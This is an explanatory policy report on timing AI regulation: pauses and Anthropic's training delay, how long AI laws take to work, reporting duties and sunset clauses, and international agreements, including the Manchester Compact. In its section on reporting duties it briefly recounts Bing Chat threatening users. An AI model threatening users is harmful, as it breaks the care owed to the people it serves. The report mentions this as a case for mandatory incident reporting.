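The inputs are judgements rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and several other figures from the AI Futures Project, and set the productivity of safety research to match the project's view that a particular system of regulation would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard.

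Some of the conclusions depend less on these judgements than others. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give much lower risks, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent and research were as productive as in the scenario, an immediate pause would cut the risk to about 1 percent, and the best starting date would be the same. If the risk were 75 percent but research were half as productive, the same pause would cut it to about 37 percent instead of 15. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, a pause followed by the same path would only add danger.

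Better evidence about research productivity would therefore be valuable. Suppose a regulator wants to guarantee that the risk never exceeds about 5 percent a month and that no advance arrives more than 12 months late. If research might be less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can guarantee both. If the regulator can rule out productivity below 69 percent of Gan's figure, one policy works, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If it can rule out productivity below Gan's figure, the loss falls to 4.1 percent.

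### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, without waiting for a clear sign of danger, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to projects including alignment.

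Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland reports a much smaller effect on the pace of AI. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

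For security, the delay gives Anthropic the full six weeks, because thieves can't steal weights that don't exist yet. For alignment, the benefit depends on what the reassigned staff can learn. If 100 people worked on safety for those six weeks, they would contribute about 12 person-years. By comparison, six weeks of the pause in Gan's scenario would remove about 23 percent of the later hazard, but that pause stops all dedicated research on stronger models.

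Outsiders also need to know whether a company has slowed down. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and be using the time for later stages of their training. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said of earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators whose access is similar to employees', and they could check what the company does with the six weeks.

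Anthropic is also trying a rule that it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic followed the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

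*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the 14-day rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day rule by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even 126 days is only about a third of the shortest delay that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

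## Timing AI regulation

A 60-day waiting period might gain 126 days, but few legislatures could pass a law in that time. California took about a year to turn a proposal into a law in force, and the European Union will have taken more than seven years to apply all of its AI Act. Governments therefore have to start work on most rules while the warnings are still vague.

### Two dilemmas

Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to help governments with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable.

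David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The two dilemmas refer to partly different quantities in the two-signal model:

| | Problem with acting early | Problem with acting late |
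|---|---|---|
| Evidence dilemma | The rule averts little (low a), costs too much (high C) or answers a false alarm (high f) | The harm comes first (low q), or the response averts less of it (low b) |
| Collingridge's dilemma | The signal is poor (low h, high f) | The response costs more (high D) and averts less (low b) |

In Collingridge's version, the remedy gets worse even if no harm has occurred. If hospitals come to rely on an AI model for diagnosis, for instance, switching it off may endanger patients. Collingridge therefore favoured decisions that people can correct later. For a hospital, that could mean keeping staff who can still diagnose patients themselves.

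Neither dilemma settles when to act, because each includes drawbacks to acting early and to waiting but doesn't compare them. Which drawbacks are greater depends heavily on how long a rule takes to work.

### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted AI systems by risk, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs. The table compares the Act with three US state laws on the developers of the most capable models. "Adoption" is when the EU published the final text or a governor signed the state law.

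| Rule | Duties begin | Time since proposal | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: first bans | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 7 months |
| EU: general-purpose models, with enforcement | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 2 years |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | 3 years 5 months |
| EU: high-risk systems inside products | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | 4 years |
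| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | about 1 year | 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | almost 2 years | 1 year |
| Illinois's SB 315: disclosure | January 2027 | more than 6 months | 6 months |
| Illinois's SB 315: audits | January 2028 | more than 18 months | 18 months |

The EU figures include two postponements. The rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and medical devices, were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

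Even postponing the AI Act's deadlines took more than eight months. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the postponement on November 19, 2025, and lawmakers separated it from a larger package to speed it up. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline it was meant to move.

The states were faster, partly because their laws required less and they could copy each other. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as largely modelled on California's and New York's. But these times cover only bills that became law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took almost two years to get a law into force.

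A test of a finished AI model three months before release would leave too little time to put any of these laws in place before the release. Legislators spent most of a year on California's law before Newsom signed it, and it took effect three months later. A government that waits for such a test can therefore use only the powers it already has.

Executive orders are quicker than laws but easier to undo. President Joe Biden signed one on AI in October 2023, and President Donald Trump overturned it in January 2025. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) noted that this might permanently stall a rule, proposed by the Commerce Department under the order, that would require developers to report on their models and computing power.

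### What a vague warning can justify

Casper and colleagues distinguish process rules, which limit how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. In the food industry, a nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Process rules usually cost less, so a lower probability of harm can justify them. The main kinds of AI rule can be ranked in a similar way:

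| Rule | Cost | What repeal would recover | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Low | Future costs | California's SB 53 |
| Standby powers | Low until used | Nearly everything, if never used | The EU's power to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Independent audits | Moderate | Future costs | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Licensing | High if officials can refuse or delay | Future costs, but not lost time | A mild form in Illinois |
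| Bans | Very low to very high | Future use, but not lost research or sales | The EU's ban on "nudifier" apps |

Illinois's form of licensing is mild because it requires paperwork rather than proof of safety. A developer covered by the law must file a current disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state (DLA Piper, 2026). A licence that required a regulator to find each model safe could delay useful products for months, and would need stronger evidence of danger to justify it.

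The benefits lost to a ban depend on what it covers. The EU's nudifier ban, which the Omnibus added, covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It addresses a harm that is already occurring and forbids almost nothing of value, so a late, precise warning was enough to justify it. A ban on training more capable models would mean losing large benefits, and the case for it would have to rest mostly on forecasts.

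A government also has to consider whether the harm can be undone. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, rank dangers by urgency and by how widespread, lasting and reversible their consequences could be. They recommend assessment before deployment for urgent dangers whose consequences would be widespread and hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring and adjustment where widespread effects build up slowly, as in employment or education. The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be permanent but the rule could later be reversed.

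### Reporting duties and standby powers

A reporting duty is a hedge because it makes a later response faster. When a serious danger appears, the regulator already knows which companies have relevant models, what protections they use and whom to call. The duty also improves later warnings, because a report of a near miss at one company can reveal a weakness that others share.

Companies often have little reason to share such information voluntarily. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems, but Casper and colleagues point out that it never published a report on the technical and organisational choices that caused them. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers if the records could be used against them in court, so some evidence may never exist unless the law requires it.

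In the running example, suppose a reporting law raises the chance that conclusive intelligence arrives in time from 50 to 70 percent. Suppose also that a standby power lets the government act at once, which raises the share of the loss that a late response averts from 30 to 50 percent. For a government with no forecast, the reporting law alone is worth up to $0.36 billion and the standby power alone up to $1 billion. Together they are worth up to $1.76 billion, which is $0.4 billion more than the sum of their separate values.

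On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer for refusing. The Commission would still have to investigate and justify its decision, but it would not need a new law.

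Reporting rules also differ in how quickly developers must give a warning. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The 12 extra days could matter a great deal if a fault like the one in GPT-6.2 Astra were discovered only after release.

Many countries have no dependable system for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for doing so.

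More information does not always make a warning clearer. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, discusses "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. A regulator that receives thousands of reports but can read only a few may miss the important one. The value of a reporting law therefore depends on hiring people who can interpret the reports.

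### Sunset and review clauses

Lawmakers can write a rule so that it is easier to undo later. A sunset clause ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it. A review clause requires officials to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force until someone changes it.

Suppose the early response in the running example is a rule that costs $1.2 billion a year for ten years, or $12 billion in total. After three years, the government learns whether the danger is real. If it never repeals needless rules, the probability of harm must exceed 13.3 percent to justify this one. If it always repeals them, a false alarm costs $3.6 billion, and the required probability falls to about 4.4 percent. If it repeals them half the time, the required probability is about 9 percent. The government in the example puts the probability of harm at 10 percent before any forecast, so a 50 percent chance of repeal would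 be enough to justify adopting the rule without waiting for an alarm.

A sunset clause can also end a rule that is still needed, if legislators can't agree to renew it. Suppose a real danger is equally likely to strike in any of the ten years. After an alarm, a rule that expires in year three if it proves needless is still better than a permanent one if the chance that a needed rule will lapse is below about 40 percent. Where the legislature is often deadlocked, a review clause may be safer.

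#### Whether governments repeal needless rules

These benefits depend on governments removing rules when an alarm proves false. Governments sometimes do this, but it can take decades. The US Congress required warning labels on products containing saccharin in 1977, after studies linked the sweetener to cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism behind the rat cancers did not apply to people, and Congress repealed the requirement in 2000. A label costs little, but a needless licensing system that lasted 23 years would be expensive.

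Recent changes to AI rules are poor evidence that governments relax rules when warnings prove false. Trump overturned Biden's order on taking office, without a finding that the dangers were imaginary. The EU delayed its high-risk rules largely because the standards were late. It also weakened some other rules, for example by requiring companies to support their employees' understanding of AI rather than ensure it, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendment as maintaining the law's main provisions. Politics and practical problems seem to have mattered more than new evidence about risk, so a government should not count on prompt repeal when it decides how much evidence an early rule needs.

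### The dispute over evidence

People who favour "evidence-based AI policy" disagree with their critics mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, and several members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

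The two-signal model supports this standard for expensive rules that are hard to reverse. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and could have exposed them to lawsuits. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and incident reporting. The evidence had grown in the meantime, so the difference in cost may not fully explain why he signed it. But SB 53 was also much cheaper, so a lower probability of harm was enough to justify it.

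Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the more basic objection that estimates of the probability of disaster from advanced AI are meaningless, because no past data exist to calibrate them. This is a serious problem for a $12 billion response that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 13.3 percent, since nobody can show whether the true figure is 5 percent or 20. It matters less for cheap rules. If the reporting law in the earlier example cost $20 million, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.6 percent. A government can sometimes be confident that the probability of a danger is above such a low threshold without knowing it precisely.

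Casper and colleagues reply that demanding strong evidence can prevent people from collecting it. Companies hold much of the evidence, and some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Industries have also called for more research to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s.

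Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. When they compared countries in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. The three state laws have since filled several of the American gaps.

The two sides agree more about these rules than they appear to. Bommasani's group also called for a register of models, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role. Some supporters of evidence-based policy want governments to require more disclosure and to protect outside researchers who test models. They also favour agreeing in advance which evidence should lead to which response, much as aid organisations do with their triggers.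 The two sides still disagree mainly about substantive rules, where weak evidence is a better reason to wait.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the drawbacks of process rules as negligible. They defend registering every model whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing, arguing that a badly chosen threshold would only create some unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss dangerous models. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, instead of when they train it. A rule based only on training would not account for that improvement, and officials might wrongly assume that an unregistered model is safe.

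#### Three criticisms of early rules

Critics of early regulation worry that lawmakers will aim at the wrong harm. For example, the AI Act's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, and ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half later. Lawmakers corrected this by adding a chapter on general-purpose models to the bill they were already negotiating. This was probably faster than starting a new law, so the early effort had some value even though its first target was incomplete. In the running example, however, the early response has to avert about 69 percent of the loss to be worth more than the late one, and a costly rule that misses the main danger will usually fall short of that.

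The second criticism is about compliance costs. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus has only given the EU more time. A delay postpones compliance spending, but it doesn't make an excessive rule worthwhile or help companies that had already paid to meet the 2026 deadline.

Costs can rise further when each government writes its own rules. Law firms disagree about how much U.S. state laws differ. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as an emerging patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right, each additional state that copies the rules adds little to a developer's costs. Illinois's audit requirement is an exception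 because no other state has one, but it doesn't start until 2028, which gives developers time to prepare.

The third criticism is that early rules become entrenched. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule because it keeps out competitors, and officials may defend it because they administer it. The AI Act has kept its main provisions despite strong pressure to simplify it, which fits this concern. But entrenchment also protects useful rules when interest fades temporarily, as when several years pass without an accident. Biden's order lacked that protection. Entrenchment is therefore a stronger argument against expensive early rules than against cheap ones, which cost little even if nobody repeals them.

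## Timing international agreements on AI

A national law can't slow down developers in other countries, and a government may fear that its own rules will give a rival the lead. Strict limits on the most dangerous AI research therefore probably need an agreement between several governments. A precise warning can prevent an agreement that a vague one would have allowed, so the time to seek an agreement is not necessarily when each government would choose to act alone. Blackwell's ordering and the guarantee that more information never hurts don't rule this out, because they apply to someone deciding alone.

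### The veil of uncertainty

People find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will favour. Kolstad traces this idea, the "veil of uncertainty", to a 1985 book by Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that people who can't foresee their own position tend to accept arrangements that others would call fair. Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties in 1994. MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggested bargain between the United States and China also relies on it.

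Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled three countries that can each reduce a shared pollutant. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, later extended the model to any number of countries. In their version with three, each country has a different benefit, b, from each unit of reduction, and the possible values are 1, 2 and 3. A country's payoff is

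b × (total reduction) − (own reduction)²/2

A country acting alone does best if it cuts pollution by its own b. Members of an agreement maximise their joint payoff, so each cuts pollution by the sum of the members' values of b.

Suppose the countries negotiate before they know which value of b each will have. Each country's expected value of b is 2. If all three sign, each reduces by 6 and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18 = 18. If one stays out, it reduces by 2 while the others reduce by 4 each, and it expects a payoff of 2 × 10 − 2 = 18. In the model, a country signs when it would gain nothing by staying out, so all three sign.

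If the countries learn their values first, their payoffs are:

| Country's benefit (b) | All three sign | This country stays out and the other two sign | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The country that benefits least now refuses to sign. The other two can't sustain an agreement by themselves, because the country with a b of 2 would get 9.5 with it and 10 without it. The total payoff falls from 54 to 29, even though every country is better informed. Na and Shin concluded that countries are more likely to cooperate the sooner they negotiate, and that better scientific information may do harm.

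Payments between countries can get them all to sign even when they know who benefits most. If the country with a b of 3 pays the one with a b of 1 between 10.5 and 13.5, none of the three gains by staying out, and all of them sign. Finus and Pintassilgo find that, with suitable payments and at least ten countries, the total payoff is higher if countries learn their values before negotiating. Countries that differ more have more to gain from cooperating, if they can share the gains.

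Payments may work less well for AI. A country that expects to lead could offer others access to its models or a share of the revenue. But if its lead also gave it military dominance, the others would have no way to make it keep its promises. They would have more bargaining power before anyone knew which country would lead.

### When countries should learn first

The three countries in the example know how much a reduction is worth to the world, but not how the benefits will be divided. In the opposite case, a danger threatens everyone equally, but its size is uncertain.

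Suppose b is the same for all three countries and is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they never learn which, each reduces by 6 and expects a payoff of 18, as before. If they learn b first, each reduces by 3 when b is 1 and by 9 when it is 3, for an average payoff of 22.5. All three still sign, because learning b doesn't put their interests in conflict. The average payoff is higher because they no longer reduce too much when b is 1 or too little when it is 3.

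In the model in Kolstad and Ulph's *Learning and international environmental agreements* (2008), a worse shared danger leads to a smaller treaty. Each country either pollutes, which earns it 1, or does not. Each unit of pollution harms every country by an amount γ, which may turn out to be high or low. Treaty members stop polluting only if the total harm that one unit does to them is at least the 1 its polluter gains, which requires at least 1/γ members. Any country beyond that number can leave without causing the others to resume polluting, so it does. When γ is higher, fewer members are needed, so the treaty is smaller.

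Suppose there are 20 countries and γ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Full cooperation would save 100 on average compared with no treaty. If the countries learn nothing, four sign, and the treaty saves 20 on average. If they learn γ before deciding whether to sign, ten sign when it is 0.1 and two when it is 0.5, and the average saving is 14. If they learn γ after signing but before deciding whether to pollute, only two sign, and the average saving is 9.

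The two models reach different conclusions because they give countries different ways to respond to new information. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, each country can adjust how much it reduces pollution, so learning the size of the danger improves its choice. In Kolstad and Ulph's, each country either pollutes or doesn't, so the information mainly changes which countries sign. An AI agreement could resemble either model. A ban on training AI systems above a certain size is all or nothing, whereas governments could adjust a limit on the speed of development as they learned more.

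Whether it is better to negotiate before learning also depends on other assumptions. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended Na and Shin's model to many countries and found that negotiating before or after learning made no significant difference. Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph (2013) found that learning can help a treaty if countries are only mildly averse to risk, but can hurt it if they are more averse. These models give governments a reason to sign early when the next piece of news is likely to show who will win, but they don't support a general rule of signing before much is known.

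Tests of advanced AI often reveal both how close the danger is and who is ahead. If a test showed that a model could automate AI research, every government would learn that the danger was closer and which company, and therefore which country, was ahead.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Some disasters happen only if countries cross a threshold. If they know where that threshold is, cooperation can be much easier than in the models above. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with groups of ten people playing for money. Each player could give up to 20 chips to the group, ten at a cost of €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip given earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the players gave fewer than 150 chips in total, each lost €15.

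Without the risk of losing €15, a selfish player would give nothing, because a chip costs at least €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to the giver. If each of the ten players gives 15 chips, each pays €6 and the group reaches the threshold. A player who gives even one chip fewer brings the total down to 149 and loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as the others give their share. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett describes nature itself as enforcing such an agreement.

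Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every number equally likely. The group would do best to give all 200, because each chip above 100 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05, each player gains €0.20 per chip, and the group gains €2. But the giver pays €1 and gets back only €0.20, so each player is tempted to hold back and hope the threshold is lower.

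The players behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew the threshold, most groups avoided the disaster. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, did little harm to cooperation. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and the groups gave too little to have much chance of avoiding the disaster. Players also proposed more than they pledged and pledged more than they gave, so ambitious promises were a poor guide to what they would give.

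Narrowing the range of uncertainty helps only if it becomes narrow enough. With these payoffs, a player near the top of the range has a reason to give the last expensive chip only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Scientists who narrowed it from 100 chips to 50 would have halved the uncertainty without removing the temptation to hold back. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction that such a dividing line exists and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Like a signal too weak to change one person's decision, an improved warning may be worth nothing to a group until it reduces the uncertainty past that line.

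The effect of a vague warning on an agreement depends on what the warning leaves uncertain. Doubt about who will win makes agreement easier. Doubt about how bad the disaster would be seems to matter little if everyone expects it to be very bad, but doubt about how far countries can go before it happens undermines agreement.

AI warnings are vague in this last way too. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, so a government can always hope that one more step is safe. Governments could agree on a limit that is easy to observe, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. But a country that went slightly over the cap would not expect certain disaster, so governments would need inspections and penalties to enforce it.

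### Why rivals distrust warnings

So far, this report has assumed that everyone receives the same warning. In a race, one competitor may receive it first and gain if the others slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

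In the model, labs that fear losing their position wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. A rival also has reason to distrust whatever a lab shares if that lab discloses only the evidence that makes a danger look severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

The running example illustrates how much suspicion matters, though these figures are not from the model. In that example, an alarm raises the probability of harm from 10 to 28 percent. Suppose the alarm comes from a rival, and the government suspects that the rival would invent an alarm in 60 percent of the cases where its forecast gave none. The alarm then raises the probability only to about 12.6 percent, below the 13.3 percent that justifies an early response. If the government could expose half of the invented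 alarms, an alarm it had not exposed would raise the probability to about 16.6 percent, and the government should respond early.

An early, vague warning may persuade a rival government more than a late, precise one. If only one company can run the test behind a detailed result, the rival may suspect a trick. It may give more weight to a rough result that its own scientists have reproduced.

Even a public disaster might not stop an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. A limited disaster makes each side more worried about a catastrophe, but it doesn't make losing the race more attractive. If each side believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's, the disaster can even speed the race up, because each has a stronger reason to finish first. In the model, such a warning helps only if it leads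 to legal liability, an agreement to share the winnings, or other rules that change the rewards.

### The ozone treaties

Governments have sometimes reached an agreement while the science was in doubt and tightened it as the evidence improved. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments began negotiating in 1982. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research, monitoring and the exchange of information but set no limits on CFCs.

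In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists were still arguing about its cause in September 1987, when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence against CFCs grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

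Governments responded to ozone depletion in stages, as aid organisations do before floods. The Vienna Convention required so little of them that they could justify it on weak evidence, and it gave them a forum in which to negotiate limits. They adopted the Montreal Protocol only 30 months later. The protocol required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. We can't easily tell how much time the convention saved, because some governments were already acting. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978.

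AI differs from CFCs in several ways. A few large companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive. A country that kept producing CFCs could earn some money but not gain lasting power over its neighbours. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes situations in which two states would both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each fears that the other would keep going and win. When the two are nearly level, this fear can outweigh the fear of catastrophe, and both race.

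The process was also slow, taking twenty-two years from the first warning to the phase-out in industrial countries. Ozone loss built up gradually, so a weak first limit was still useful and governments had time to strengthen it. An AI agreement that began with a convention in 2027 and followed the same timetable would impose its first limits in 2030 or later.

### How long an AI agreement would take to work

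Checking compliance could take longer than negotiating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows why the delay in catching a cheat matters so much. Suppose two companies agree to develop AI at a fraction g of full speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If the other notices only after a time L, the cheat has gained a lead of

L × (1 − g)

If an agreement limits development to half of full speed, a violator working at full speed gains a three-month lead when detection takes six months, but only about two weeks when it takes one month. Amodei has said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a three-month lead could decide the race.

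In this model, no agreement to go slowly can last if the danger from racing is too small compared with the reward for going faster, however fast detection is. Racing also remains a possible outcome whenever there is any delay in detection, because each company will race if it expects the other to. A credible warning and a good inspection system therefore depend on each other. The warning gives companies a reason to slow down together, and inspection lets each trust that the other has slowed down.

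Some checks need little or no new technology. Satellites can show large data centres, while electricity use and chip sales give a rough idea of how much computing they do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also mentions evaluators, such as METR, who work inside a company and follow the state of its research. A company could admit them within weeks. But a government might not accept foreign inspectors in laboratories that also do military work, and inspectors can't watch a site they don't know about.

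Finding out what a data centre is computing without seeing a company's secrets is harder. That would require monitoring devices, or features built into the chips, that a rival government trusted and couldn't defeat. Engineers would have to design them, let each side try to break them, and then install the devices or wait for owners to replace older chips.

| What inspectors would check | Main method | Rough time before it could support an agreement |
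|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Satellites, electricity records and chip sales | Months |
| Whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace | Evaluators inside the company | Months to a year, if governments allow it |
| What the chips are computing | Monitoring devices attached to existing chips | Several years |
| The same, with less reliance on inspectors | Features built into new chips | Five years or more |
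| Whether secret sites exist | Intelligence and whistleblowers | Partly possible now, but never certain |

These times are judgements, and AI may shorten the engineering. It can do less about the time governments need to trust the result.

The total response time also depends on the order of the work. If governments took three years to negotiate limits and then four years to develop the devices to check them, the response would take seven years, but it would take only four if engineers started at the same time as the diplomats. Developing the devices early is a hedge, since it costs little compared with slowing AI and commits no government to a limit. It also gives rivals a way to check each other's warnings, which makes a later precise warning more persuasive.

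### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On November 30, Burnham named the proposal the Manchester Compact and argued that it was urgent.

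An early, vague warning from the British government's AI Security Institute prompted Burnham's call for global action on AI. The institute had written that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it called this "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. It named no date and no level of capability at which control would fail.

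*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

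The proposal is closer to the Vienna Convention than to the Montreal Protocol. It sets no limit on how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop one, so governments don't have to agree on where the danger begins. Incident reports would make a precise warning more likely to arrive in time, and independent checks would give other governments a reason to believe it. Both would be useful even if the institute's fears proved wrong.

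The weakness of the Manchester Compact is that governments can easily accept broad principles and then ignore them. G20 agreements are not legally binding. G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued earlier the same year, dealt with industry and jobs, and members supported it voluntarily. A government can promise to encourage apprenticeships much more easily than it can admit foreign experts to its leading laboratories. To speed up a later response, the Manchester Compact would need to settle practical details, such as who may inspect a company, how quickly they get access and which findings would lead governments to resume negotiations.

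Some of this work could begin before any government signs an agreement. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies. If scientists from several countries learned to run the same tests, a later warning would be harder to dismiss as one country's trick.

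Burnham hopes to secure the Compact during Britain's presidency in 2027 but has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November. Britain's own AI law may have to wait, though. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will put international agreement ahead of dedicated domestic legislation. If ministers introduced a bill only after the summit and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, the law would take effect around the end of 2028, about a year after the summit. They could save much of that year by drafting the bill while the diplomats negotiate.
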